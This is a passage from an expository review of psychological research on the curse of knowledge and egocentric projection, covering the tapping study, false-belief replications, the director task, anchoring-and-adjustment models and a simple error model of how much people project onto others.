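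The researchers suggest that less biased traders were more active and so moved prices in the right direction. Traders had some idea of how well they had done, and the less biased half made about 56% of the bids, offers and trades. But this difference seems too small to explain a halving of the bias on its own.

The closest parallel outside the laboratory is an investment bank that prices shares for a public that knows less than the bank does. A bank that cannot ignore its private information will charge too much for good shares and too little for bad ones. This would help buyers in one respect, because prices would reflect quality that they can't see. Camerer and colleagues make a similar point about a seller who lowers the price of a defective car because the defect seems obvious to him.

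They also cite bargaining experiments in which one person knows how much money there is to divide and the other doesn't. The informed person could make the same offer whatever the total, but people offer more when there is more to divide. The researchers take this as a failure to ignore private information, though a sense of fairness would lead to the same behaviour.

The less informed person can also be one's earlier self. After an event, people tend to think it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes two ways of measuring it. In the memory design, people answer a question, learn the correct answer, and later try to recall their original answer. In the hypothetical design, they learn the correct answer first, then say what they, or someone like them, would have answered without knowing it.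 Camerer and colleagues think this bias makes principals too harsh on agents whose sensible decisions turned out badly, and suggest it may inflate awards in liability cases.

### Tapping out a tune

The most famous demonstration of the curse comes from Newton's (1990) unpublished doctoral dissertation, *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions*. Each tapper chose one of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tapped its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, listeners named 2.5% of the 120 songs tapped, or three. Another online summary, also called *Tappers and Listeners*, adds that the tappers had predicted 50%.

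The usual explanation is that a tapper hears the melody in her head as she taps, while the listener hears only a series of knocks. She knows that he can't hear the melody, but she can't listen to the taps without hearing it herself, which in Goldman's terms is a quarantine failure.

The gap of more than 47 points is large, but these two figures don't show how much of it comes from knowing the tune, because people may also overestimate how easy it is to recognise a song from its rhythm. A study could separate the two causes by asking people who did not know which song the tapper had chosen to predict the listeners' success, much as Camerer and colleagues did with the students who had not seen the 1980 earnings. The study also never went through journal peer review, and its numbers circulate largely through retellings like these. It illustrates the effect well but is a poor basis for estimating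 its size.

### False beliefs in adults

Developmental psychologists test whether children understand that others can hold false beliefs. In the classic task, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and someone else moves it while he is away. When asked where Maxi will look, young children tend to name its real location. Adults rarely make this mistake. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Birch and Bloom used a more sensitive measure to test whether adults make a subtler version of it.

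About 150 Yale undergraduates read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. The students estimated the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container. Some had read that the violin was now in the red container, some had read that it was in a purple one, and some had read only that Denise had moved it to "another container".

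Even someone who reasons perfectly about Vicki should give the red container some chance, since she might go back to the right spot without noticing the colour. But where the violin is now should make no difference, because she doesn't know that Denise moved it. Students who did not know where it was gave the red container a 23% chance and the blue container, where Vicki had left it, 71%. Those who knew it was in the red container gave 34% and 59%. Those who knew it was in the purple container showed no reliable bias. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge distorts adults' predictions when it points to something the other person might plausibly do anyway.

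Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, planned to use the task to measure individual ability but found a much weaker effect than they expected. They ran seven experiments, four with exactly the original pictures, on a total of 3,074 Illinois undergraduates and paid online workers. The table gives the average chance, in percent, that participants assigned to Vicki looking first in the red container.

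| Experiment | Participants | Did not know where the violin was | Knew it was in the purple container | Knew it was in the red container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch and Bloom | 150 | 23 | 19 | 34 |
| Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 1 (yellow replaced purple) | 460 | 23.2 | 19.7 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 527 | 22.2 | 30.7 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 319 | 25.2 | 23.0 | 28.9 |
| 4 | 304 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 24.3 |
| 5 | 305 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
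| 6 | 242 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 30.9 |
| 7 | 917 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 22.1 |

In six of the seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container a higher chance than people who did not know where the violin was. But only the second experiment reproduced the original gap of 11 points, and it seems doubtful that knowing the violin's location caused it. People who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one a high rating, as did 134 people in an extra condition, who read that Denise had rearranged the containers but nothing about her moving the violin. Something other than knowing where the violin was must have raised those ratings.

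Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt express the size of the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Birch and Bloom's result for knowledge corresponds to a *d* of 0.47, and the seven experiments combined give 0.20. The estimate for plausibility, which compares people who knew the violin was in the red container with those who knew it was in the purple one, fell from 0.65 to 0.24. With about 50 people in each group, the original study had roughly a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. An 80% chance would require 394 people in each group.

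A later study, *Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'* (Abutto, 2023), analysed data from 374 online participants. It is a Stanford student project and has not been peer reviewed. Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container 24.0%, compared with 20.5% for those who did not know where the violin was. The difference was not statistically reliable, and Abutto reported a failure to replicate the main finding. But the effect size, a *d* of about 0.19, is almost exactly what Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's estimate predicts. Participants also rated the blue container higher when they knew where the violin was, which is the opposite of what the curse of knowledge implies, though this difference was not reliable either.

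In the false-belief task, knowing the truth seems to shift adults' answers by about 5 points out of 100. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt doubt that an effect of this size matters much in everyday life, and cite evidence that adults in conversation quickly take into account what others believe. They also doubt that the task measures egocentrism cleanly, because keeping two versions of events in mind may itself change people's answers.

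Studies in which people estimate what share of others know a fact have found larger effects, with *d* ranging from 0.38 to over 1, according to *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022). Part of that difference may reflect sound inference rather than the curse itself. If someone happens to know the capital of Burkina Faso, that is some evidence that other people know it, for the reason Dawes gave. It is not evidence if she knows the answer only because an experimenter has just taught it to her.

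### Suppressing the answer or mistaking its ease

Psychologists have proposed two main mechanisms for the curse of knowledge. One is a failure of inhibition, in which the predictor does not fully suppress the answer while she reasons about somebody who lacks it, and this biases her prediction. The other is fluency misattribution, in which the answer comes to mind easily because she is familiar with it, and she mistakes that ease for a sign that the question is easy for everyone.

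In the detective novel example, a failure of inhibition would mean that the culprit's name keeps intruding when the woman thinks about her friend's suspicions. Fluency misattribution would mean that the solution now comes to her so easily that she thinks he must be close to it. One way to tell these apart is to teach people answers that they must set aside but that don't feel familiar. These answers should still bias people if the trouble is inhibition, because people still have to suppress them, but not if the trouble is fluency.

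*Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021) describes evidence from children for the fluency explanation of this bias. Children who learned the answers to questions overestimated what others knew only if the answers were familiar to them. Their ability to inhibit their own knowledge may still affect how strong the bias is. Young children also did as well as older ones on a false-belief task that did not require them to overcome the curse of knowledge, which suggests that some of their usual failures come from the knowledge the task gives them.

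The fluency account also predicts that people could show the bias without the knowledge. A question that feels familiar might seem easy even to somebody who can't answer it. Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017), in *A ‘curse of knowledge’ in the absence of knowledge?*, argue that people misattribute fluency in this way when they estimate how many of their peers know something. A failure to inhibit one's own knowledge can't explain the bias in people who lack that knowledge.

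Tullis and Feder tested the inhibition account in adults. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answer to each, and estimated what percentage of others would know it without having studied it. They went through the set three times. A separate sample of 100 students had already answered the questions to establish their actual difficulty, and on average 44% got each one right.

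| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that participants answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Average time to answer (seconds) | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Average estimate of how many novices would know the answer | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Correlation between estimates and true difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

As the students learned the answers, their overestimate of novices' scores grew from 9 points to 12 or 13. They also became slightly worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. However, they were far from assuming that others knew what they knew, since their own score rose by 45 points while their estimate of novices rose by only 4. The initial 9-point error may already include some of the curse of knowledge, because the students had just seen each answer when they made their estimate.

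Tullis and Feder then compared how heavily each student relied on her own experience of a question (whether she got it right and how long she took) with how well that experience indicated the question's difficulty. If the students were failing to inhibit their own knowledge, they should have relied on it too much, and increasingly so as they learned. They relied on it too much in the first round, but their reliance then fell faster than its usefulness. In another experiment, reducing people's reliance on their own knowledge didn't improve their accuracy.

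Researchers have concluded that learning the answer to a question removes useful evidence of how hard it is for others. Before someone has studied a question, she can tell it is hard because she struggles with it. By the third round, she answers nearly everything correctly in about four seconds, so her own experience barely distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. Ignoring that experience doesn't help, because she has no better clue.

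This result is evidence against inhibition as an explanation of how people judge the difficulty of questions, but it is weaker evidence about the false-belief task with Vicki. In the trivia task, participants estimate how many others know a fact, so the fact they have to ignore is not itself a possible answer. In the false-belief task, a participant who fails to suppress what she knows can give too much weight to the red container. Fluency and lost evidence may explain errors about how many others know something, while weak inhibition may explain some errors about where a particular person will look.

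The Diamond Shamrock example suggests another process, in which the details that explain an outcome seem more important once people know that outcome. Researchers also have to separate these processes from egocentric anchoring, in which people start from their own view and adjust too little toward the other person's.

### Why experts misjudge beginners

Tullis and Feder note that studies across many ages and subjects have found that teachers overestimate what their students know. The curse of knowledge offers one explanation. An expert has worked through the basic material so many times that all of it feels easy, and has forgotten which parts were once hard. On this account, greater expertise can make predictions about beginners worse.

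Misjudging which topics are hard for students is a more serious problem than being too optimistic about all of them. A geography teacher who expects her class to score 12 points higher than it does on every topic can compensate by slowing the whole course down a little. If she has also lost her sense of which topics are hard, she will spend a lesson on maps the class can already read and hurry through contour lines, which it doesn't understand. In the trivia experiment, participants' sense of relative difficulty worsened modestly after only three rounds of study. The experiment doesn't show how far this loss goes over a career, and an experienced teacher has also marked many students' mistakes, which gives her evidence the participants lacked.

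Experts can also misjudge how well they explain things. *The Curse of Expertise* reports that people are more confident about explaining topics in their area of expertise, but are surprised by the gaps in their understanding when they try to explain them fully. More educated people judged themselves accurately on familiar topics in general, but not on topics from their own college major. A teacher who makes both errors will expect a lesson to be clearer than it is and the class to need less from it than it does.

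Tullis and Feder cite studies in which explicit warnings, instructions to focus on the other person's perspective, and rewards and penalties in accounting decisions all failed to remove the curse of knowledge. Their own results suggest that predictors lack evidence about beginners, which would explain these failures, because trying harder can't supply that evidence. Feedback on different problems didn't help Camerer's students either, since knowing what people had forecast for one company reveals little about forecasts for the next. To estimate how long a new colleague will need to produce a report with a program, someone who has used it for ten years would probably do better to watch one beginner try the task than to imagine being a beginner.

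## Starting from one's own view and adjusting too little

Someone who shows the curse of knowledge usually realises that the other person lacks her information, but she doesn't adjust enough for the difference. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed a model of why in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*. In their model, a person first reads the situation from her own point of view, which is quick and takes little effort. If she has reason to think the other person sees it differently, she moves her estimate away from her own view in steps and stops at the first one that seems plausible.

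Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring and adjustment in 1974 as a general shortcut for making estimates. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from 1776, which she knows is too early, and move forward until she reaches a year that seems plausible.

The shortcut leads to egocentric errors because people usually find a range of estimates plausible and stop adjusting at the edge nearest their own view. Suppose the woman who has read the end of the detective novel is guessing what share of readers suspect the butler at the halfway point, and would believe anything from 20% to 60%. She starts high, because his guilt is obvious to her, and stops when she gets down to 60%. A reader who has the same range but thinks the butler is innocent starts near zero and stops at 20%.

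Sometimes people don't adjust at all, because nothing prompts them to. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* gives the example of Prue Leith, a judge on *The Great British Bake Off*, who congratulated the 2017 winner on Twitter hours before the final was broadcast. She had forgotten that her time zone was ahead of Britain's.

Gilovich and colleagues had earlier found signs of a step-by-step process. Participants put on an embarrassing T-shirt with a picture of a pop musician and overestimated how many people in the room could identify him. When asked how they had arrived at their guess, 73% said they had considered another number first, and 72% of those said that number was higher.

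### Testing the model

Epley and colleagues predicted that people would be more egocentric when short of time, because they would make fewer adjustments, and less egocentric when paid to be accurate. People would also take longer to decide that someone sees a thing differently than they do than to decide that the person sees it the same way. Finally, their answers would lie at the edge of the plausible range closest to their own view.

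The first two studies used ambiguous messages. In one, a man called Tom leaves his friend Steve a message about a comedian, saying "you have to see him yourself to believe how hilarious he really is". Some participants had read that Tom loved the show, and others that he found the comedian arrogant and tedious, so the message sounded sincere to the first group and sarcastic to the second. Steve knew neither version, so the story participants had read should not have affected their predictions of how he would interpret the message.

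In the first study, 70 University of Chicago students rated twelve such messages from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic). Students who judged what Tom meant gave average ratings of 0.61 after the bad experiences and −0.52 after the good ones, a gap of 1.13. Students who predicted how the listener would take the messages gave averages of 0.34 and −0.27, a gap of 0.61, so they had adjusted only about halfway. In the equation Camerer and colleagues used for earnings forecasts, this corresponds to a projection weight of about 0.54, when it should have been zero.

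The second study added time pressure. Ninety-six students answered yes or no to whether the listener would hear sarcasm, and half had three seconds to respond. The hurried students answered yes 66% of the time when they knew Tom was unhappy and 28% when they knew he was pleased. For students who could take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hurried students also took longer to say the listener would disagree with their own reading (1,013 milliseconds) than to say he would share it (820).

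To test the effect of incentives, the researchers stopped 61 students outside a dining hall in Vancouver and gave them Coke and Pepsi to taste, telling them which was which. About four in five thought they could taste the difference. In a separate test, people who didn't know which drink was which had identified them correctly only half the time. The students then estimated what percentage of uninformed tasters would identify the drinks correctly. They guessed 64.8% on average, but those competing for a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate guessed 54.4%.

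This looks inconsistent with the evidence that rewards do little to remove the curse of knowledge, but extra effort could lead the cola tasters to a definite number. Anyone who thinks carefully about two unlabelled cups can work out that a guess will be right 50% of the time. A geography teacher can't use a similar calculation to judge which topics her class finds difficult, however hard she thinks.

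The fourth study provides the weakest support. Fifty-three Cornell students heard part of a Queen song played backwards. Of the 26 who were primed to listen for the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana", 23 heard them, while none of the others did. All the students then estimated what percentage of uninformed people would hear the phrase, while either nodding or shaking their heads. Earlier research had found that nodding makes people readier to accept an idea, so it should make them stop adjusting sooner. Primed students guessed 55% while nodding and 44% while shaking their heads, and unprimed students guessed 16% and 28%. The overall pattern fit the prediction and just reached significance, but neither difference was significant on its own.

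The last study tested whether people stop at the first plausible answer. Seventy-eight Harvard students read ambiguous emails with the same kind of background story. Some estimated what percentage of uninformed readers would think an email was sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they thought plausible.

| Pace and background story | Average single estimate | Lowest plausible | Highest plausible |
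|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, story suggests sarcasm | 60.8% | 59.3% | 73.2% |
| Unhurried, story suggests sincerity | 78.1% | 64.1% | 78.3% |
| Hurried, story suggests sarcasm | 44.3% | 58.6% | 73.1% |
| Hurried, story suggests sincerity | 83.1% | 65.0% | 78.2% |

Without time pressure, the single estimates were almost exactly at the egocentric edge of the range. The ranges differed by only about 5 points between the two stories, whereas the single estimates differed by 17. Epley and colleagues argue that this counts against a simpler explanation, that people blend their own view with what they know about the other person and give that knowledge too little weight. Blending should shift the range as much as the single estimate, so the estimate would stay near the middle of the range.

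The hurried students' estimates are a problem for this argument. Those who had read the sarcastic story gave an average estimate of 44%, about 14 points below the lowest figure that other hurried students thought plausible. If people stop at the first plausible value, their estimates shouldn't fall short of the plausible range. Epley and colleagues suggest that people who generate a range use a different mental process and never consider such egocentric values. That may be right, but then it is doubtful that the ranges show what the students who gave single estimates found plausible, and the unhurried result also depends on those ranges.

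Epley and colleagues also describe how adjusting too little could harm relationships. A teacher who has simplified her lesson thinks she has allowed for what her students don't know, so if they are still lost, she is likely to blame their laziness or lack of ability. A seller who thinks he has allowed for his attachment to his house may conclude that a low bidder is greedy.

### The director task

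The best-known evidence for an egocentric starting point comes from a game in which one person tells another to move objects. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, placed 16 open slots between a participant and a "director", who was really a research assistant following a script. The participant could see into every slot, but some were covered at the back so that the director couldn't see into them. Participants swapped roles for one practice round to make sure they understood what the director couldn't see.

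One arrangement had three candles of different sizes, and the director could see only the larger two. When he asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of those two. The participant could also see the smallest candle, which was in a slot hidden from the director. In the control condition, that slot held a toy monkey instead. An eye tracker recorded where each participant looked.

Twenty participants looked at the covered slot for an average of 420 milliseconds when it held a competing object such as the candle, and 178 when it didn't. The competitor delayed their first look at the correct object by about half a second and their final decision by about 1.4 seconds. A few very slow responses inflated the second figure, but the median delay was still 0.7 seconds. In 23% of these trials, participants reached for the hidden object, and they usually went on to move it, although the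 director could not have meant it. Nobody did so in the control condition.

Keysar and colleagues worried that participants might not have fully understood what the director couldn't see, so in a second experiment 40 new participants hid the objects themselves before the game. They still reached for a hidden object in 20% of trials. Keysar, Lin and Barr reported similar errors in 2003, with pairs such as a visible cassette tape and a hidden roll of sticky tape, both of which could be called "the tape".

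In *Perspective taking in children and adults*, Epley, Morewedge and Keysar (2004) used a game of this kind to compare the two groups. Children and adults were equally quick to look at the object that fitted the instruction from their own point of view, but adults were faster to correct themselves and look at the right one. The researchers concluded that adults don't outgrow childhood egocentrism but become better at correcting for it. This fits a model in which people start from their own view and then make an effort to adjust.

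### What a look at the hidden object means

The director task requires people to ignore some objects, which is difficult whether or not they are thinking about the director. Santiesteban, Shah and colleagues (2015) replaced the human director with a picture of a camera in a computer version of the task. Adults with and without autism did about as well with the camera as with the director. The researchers inferred that people solve the task by working out which objects are visible from a given position, without thinking about anyone's mind.

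Other results suggest that having to take a perspective does make the task harder. Apperly and colleagues (2010) compared people following the instructions of a pictured director with people following an arbitrary rule to ignore objects in slots with a dark background. Both groups had to ignore the same slots, but the director's group had more trouble. Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017) found that error rates depended on whether people had to take another's perspective, but not on the type of perspective. These findings are compatible with the camera result if people find it hard to work out a line of sight, whether a person's or a camera's.

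Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, argued that experiments using a camera or a drawing of a person can't show how often people think about real mental states, because neither has any. Her own version used 21 pairs of students at University College London, with real participants as both director and follower. Each follower saw four objects in a two-by-two grid, one of them on a grey background, and learned that the director's grey cell was empty. Halfway through, Rubio-Fernández secretly moved the grey cell in the director's grid, so that the director could now see the supposedly hidden object. Followers then began to hear instructions such as "the orange fish" when, as far as they knew, the director could see only one fish.

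A follower who was thinking about the director's view might wonder why she bothered to mention the colour. Sixteen of the 21 became suspicious that the director could see the hidden object, and all of them could give examples. They looked at the grey cell less and less during the first half of the game and then more again in the second, which fits their suspicion. Four others noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the grey cell. Hidden objects distracted these four least, which by the usual standard made them the best perspective-takers, but they missed what the director could see.

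So whether participants look at a hidden object doesn't settle whether they are considering the other person. The experiment is less informative about actual mistakes, because with only four objects in view nobody clicked on the wrong one. It therefore can't explain why Keysar's participants picked up objects they had hidden themselves. Rubio-Fernández argues that people normally know about more than they can see, and that the game artificially requires participants to forget this. That is a good reason to hesitate over a hidden candle, but not to move it when a visible candle fits the instruction.

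The script may be responsible for many of these mistakes. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) points out that a director who knows some objects are hidden from her would normally take extra care. In its first experiment, speakers described an object in more detail when parts of the display were covered, even though a shorter description would have distinguished it from everything else they could see. For example, they might mention a star's texture when it was the only star in view.

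Their second experiment repeated the 2003 study online with 116 pairs. Some directors had to use the original wording, and others could use their own. Listeners moved the hidden object in 51% of critical trials with the scripted wording, but in only 20% when directors chose their own words. Independent judges rated the scripted descriptions as fitting the hidden object at least as well as the intended one. They rated the directors' own descriptions as fitting the intended object much better than the hidden one, even though the directors did not know what was hidden.

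Listeners therefore seem to rely on speakers to be clear, which is usually a sensible way to save effort. They also adapt when this goes wrong, and across both groups the error rate fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. But a listener who relies on the speaker still interprets the words from her own point of view. Hawkins and colleagues' results explain why she does so and when it leads her to make mistakes, and their scripted condition shows that Keysar's original finding is real.

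### One perspective after the other, or both at once

Daphna Heller, Christopher Parisien and Suzanne Stevenson (2016) proposed that listeners consider both perspectives from the beginning. In their model, the probability that a listener gives to each object is a weighted average. Writing *w* for the weight on her own view:

P(object) = *w* · P(object | own view) + (1 − *w*) · P(object | shared view)

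"The small candle" refers to the hidden candle in the listener's own view and to the smaller visible one in the shared view. If *w* is 0.5, the two are equally likely from the start. Hawkins and colleagues report that a *w* of about 0.5 explains earlier findings better than a *w* of 0 or 1.

Early eye movements can help distinguish the models. If people start with a purely egocentric reading, what the speaker can see should not affect where they look at first. Hawkins and colleagues cite four eye-tracking studies in which it did have an effect from the earliest moments, including one whose participants included five- and six-year-old children. Keysar's participants were already looking more at shared objects than hidden ones in the five seconds before the critical instruction. Keysar and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell from their results whether knowledge of the speaker's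 view plays no part in the first stage of understanding or only a limited one.

Their participants looked at the hidden candle more than half a second sooner, on average, than at the correct one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hidden candle was the smallest of the three and so matched the words best. A listener who gave both perspectives equal weight could easily look there first.

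The effects of time pressure and incentives don't distinguish the two models either. A hurried person might make fewer adjustments or put more weight on her own view. The weighting model is consistent with both findings but doesn't predict them, because it doesn't specify what determines *w*. Hawkins and colleagues propose that people choose *w* by balancing the effort of considering another perspective against the mistakes it would prevent. Their model implies that people should put in more effort when their partner puts in less, and the falling error rates suggest that they do.

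If people start from their own answer and move away from it in steps, they should take longer to reach an answer further from their own. Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell (2013) tested this in *Anchoring and Adjustment During Social Inferences* by asking people to report their own attitudes and to judge those of another person, who was either similar or dissimilar to them. In three studies, people responded more slowly when the gap between the two answers was larger, but only when the other person was similar to them.

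The missing relationship for dissimilar targets makes it harder to attribute the result to difficult questions producing both slower and more discrepant answers, since such questions should slow people down for those targets too. Response times therefore support stepwise adjustment, but a weighting model could also explain the delay if conflict between two views takes time to resolve.

Epley and colleagues had expected the model to have this kind of limit. A logger predicting what an environmentalist thinks may consider his own opinion irrelevant and use a stereotype instead. Partisans in a dispute do tend to exaggerate how far apart their views are. Whether people generally project less onto others who are unlike them is a separate question, because someone can use her own view as evidence without starting from it.

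Early eye movements favour the view that listeners weigh both perspectives at once as speech arrives, and rule out a first stage that ignores the speaker altogether. For slower judgments, such as how many people will detect sarcasm, weighting clearly fails to predict only one of these results, that single estimates fall at the edge of the range. That result comes from 78 students, and the half who were hurried don't fit the stepwise model neatly either. The two kinds of judgment may well work differently.

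Van Boven, who had worked on the 2004 studies, and George Loewenstein described another source of egocentric error. On their account, a person predicting someone's emotions first estimates how she would feel in his situation, then adjusts for how he differs from her. If she is calm, she may misjudge how frightened she would be on a stage, and even a perfect adjustment for the difference between them will not correct that first estimate.

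### Taking a perspective and getting one

Epley and colleagues ended their 2004 article with the hope that people might avoid some conflicts by taking time to think carefully about the other person's perspective. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments testing whether such thinking makes people more accurate. The tasks included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies, and predicting a spouse's preferences. In the main comparison, some participants were told to adopt the other person's perspective and others were not.

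Most people asked beforehand expected that an instruction to take the other person's perspective would help. The experiments found no consistent improvement. If anything, the instruction slightly reduced accuracy overall, and it sometimes made people more confident. It did make them less egocentric, but what they used in place of their own view was no more accurate.

This is consistent with the sarcasm and cola studies, where the predictors knew something that the targets didn't, so moving away from their own view was bound to help. But when someone predicts which film her husband would enjoy, her own taste may be good evidence, and giving it less weight can make her less accurate, as Hoch found, unless she has better evidence to use instead.

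In the final experiment, talking to the other person made participants' predictions more accurate, but trying to imagine that person's perspective did not. This is unsurprising, since a conversation provides information about the other person that imagination can't. The host with the chilli stew could get that information by phoning her guest and asking how hot he likes his food. Asking depends on a truthful answer, though, which a negotiator, for example, can't always expect from the other side.

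## How the error changes as the other person becomes less similar

If the host can't ask her guest how hot he likes his food, her own taste is still some evidence about his, and it is stronger evidence the more alike they are. The size of an egocentric error depends on how much the predictor projects and how much error each unit of projection adds. The amount of projection depends on the predictor, while the error per unit depends on how closely the two minds are actually related. Egocentric errors therefore don't have to get steadily worse as people become more different. Someone who projected less whenever the error per unit rose could keep the egocentric part of her error small even for people very unlike her.

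### What projection costs

The cost follows from a short calculation. Measure each person's state, such as a liking for chilli, in standard deviations, the usual unit for how far individuals typically lie from their group's average. Let *s* be the host's distance from the average of her own group. Her guest's state, *t*, counted from the same starting point, is:

*t* = *b* + *c* · *s* + noise

Here *b* is the group difference, the gap between the averages of the host's group and the guest's. The actual similarity, *c*, is the correlation between her state and his. If *c* is 0.4, a host who likes chilli one standard deviation more than her group's average should expect her guest to like it 0.4 standard deviations more than his group's average. The noise is the part of his taste that hers doesn't predict. If tastes vary equally in both groups, its average square is 1 − *c*².

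The host's prediction is *w* · *s* + *k* · *b*, where *w* is her projection weight and *k* is the anticipated share, the fraction of the group difference that she allows for. Subtracting the prediction from the truth leaves an error of:

(1 − *k*) · *b* + (*c* − *w*) · *s* + noise

Now square this and average it over many pairs of hosts and guests. The products of different parts average out to zero, because *s* is zero on average and unrelated to the noise. Since the average of *s*² is 1, the result is:

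expected squared error = (1 − *c*²) + (*w* − *c*)² + (1 − *k*)²*b*²

The term 1 − *c*² is uncertainty that the host can't remove however well she uses her own taste. The term (*w* − *c*)² is the error she adds by giving her taste the wrong weight, and it is the same whether she gives it too much or too little by the same amount. The term (1 − *k*)²*b*² is the error she adds by misjudging how far the two groups differ. It grows with the square of the gap, so ignoring a gap of two standard deviations adds four times as much error as ignoring a gap of one.

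The best weight follows from algebra rather than from an empirical finding. The penalty for misweighting is zero when *w* equals *c*, so the host should weight her own taste by its actual correlation with the guest's. The table assumes that the groups have the same average (*b* = 0) and that she gives her own taste a weight of 0.4 whoever the guest is.

| Actual similarity (*c*) | Error with *w* fixed at 0.4 | Error if she ignores her own taste (*w* = 0) | Error with the best weight (*w* = *c*) |
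|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With a guest whose taste correlates 0.4 with hers, she projects the right amount and reduces her error by 16%. With an unrelated guest, projecting the same amount makes her error larger than if she had ignored her own taste. At a similarity of 0.2, projection neither helps nor hurts, because it reduces error only when *w* is less than twice *c*. Krueger and Clement's students, who relied on their own answers about twice as heavily as the evidence warranted, were close to that point.

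A small increase in projection also adds more error when the other person is less similar. If the host raises the weight on her own taste from 0.4 to 0.5, her error grows by 0.01 for the most similar guest in the table, 0.09 for the unrelated guest, and 0.13 for the guest whose taste is slightly opposite to hers.

Negative similarity is unusual in matters of taste but common between rivals. If two neighbours support opposing football clubs and one is elated after Saturday's matches, the other is probably miserable. An elated fan who understood this would predict her neighbour's mood better by assuming the opposite of her own than by ignoring her own. So for a predictor who gives her own state the best weight, unrelated minds are the hardest to predict, and opposite ones are easier.

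The difference between group averages can matter more than any of this. Suppose people where the guest comes from like chilli one standard deviation less, on average, than people where the host grew up. If the host ignores this difference, her error rises by 1.00, which is more than the whole error with the most similar guest in the table. If she allows for half the difference, her error rises by only 0.25. If she thinks the difference is twice its real size, her error rises by 1.00 again.

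Egocentric error therefore grows with difference only if *w* and *k* don't adjust to it. Even if the host always used the best values, her error would rise from 0.84 to 1.00 as similarity fell to zero, but only because she would have lost a source of information.

### Projecting less onto people who seem different

Daniel Ames, a psychologist at Columbia Business School, proposed in 2004 that people estimate what a group thinks either by projecting or by stereotyping, which means applying a general belief about the group, and that their choice depends on how similar to themselves they think the group is. He ran three studies, using both existing and induced perceptions of similarity. When people perceived more similarity, they projected more and stereotyped less, both for groups they belonged to and for groups they didn't.

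In *Polar Opposites* (The Jury Expert, 2012), Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth cite Ames's finding that college students attributed their own preferences, such as a desire for body piercings or a view on capital punishment, to students at their own university but not to students at other universities. Students at different universities probably resemble each other nearly as much on capital punishment as students at the same university do, so anyone who disregarded their own view altogether would have ignored useful evidence.

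The broadest evidence comes from Robbins and Krueger's (2005) review and meta-analysis, *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*. They found that people project more strongly onto in-groups, the groups they belong to, than onto out-groups. Individual studies, such as the one in which students projected onto their own sex but not the opposite one, have often found no reliable projection onto out-groups, but across the pooled studies projection onto out-groups was still positive.

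That result bears on a disagreement about why people project. The induction hypothesis holds that people generalise from themselves to others, but less confidently to groups they don't belong to. The differentiation hypothesis holds that people want to see out-groups as unlike themselves, so projection onto out-groups should disappear or even turn negative. Overall, the meta-analysis favours induction and gives little support to negative projection, though some evidence supports differentiation. Lerman and Sadin found in 2016 that white American voters usually stereotyped black politicians as left-leaning, while black voters mostly attributed their own attitudes to those politicians.

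Good reasoners should project somewhat less onto people from other groups. If a person's own choice is a sample of one, as Dawes argued, it is a sample from her own group. It is evidence about another group only to the extent that the two groups tend to agree, so *w* should be smaller for out-groups but usually still above zero. A meta-analysis of how strongly people project can't establish whether the drop is the right size without data on how similar the groups are on each question.

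Projecting less onto an out-group can also lead to in-group favoritism. *Social projection and cognitive differentiation co-explain self-enhancement and in-group favoritism*, a preprint, describes the Inductive Reasoning Model that Krueger and colleagues set out in 2024. The model assumes that people believe they have more good attributes than bad ones, and that they project their own attributes onto others when they are uncertain. If so, someone who projects more strongly onto her own group than onto an out-group will credit her own group with more of her virtues, even if she feels no hostility toward the out-group.

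### Cold and thirst

Bodily states are a cleaner test than attitudes of whether people adjust their projection sensibly, because a person's group often does tell us something about his attitudes. In *Social projection of transient drive states*, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) found that thirsty people see others as thirstier. Part of the evidence came from people who were about to exercise or had just finished, and who imagined being lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised expected thirst to bother them more.

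O'Brien and Ellsworth asked whether this error depends on who the other person is. In January 2011, they approached 120 University of Michigan students, half inside the library and half at a bus stop nearby, where the temperature averaged 6°F (about −14°C). Each student read about someone who goes hiking in winter to take a break from a political campaign and gets lost with no food, water or extra clothes. The hiker was either a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights or a right-wing Republican who opposed them. The students judged the hiker's condition and then said whether the hiker's politics were similar to their own.

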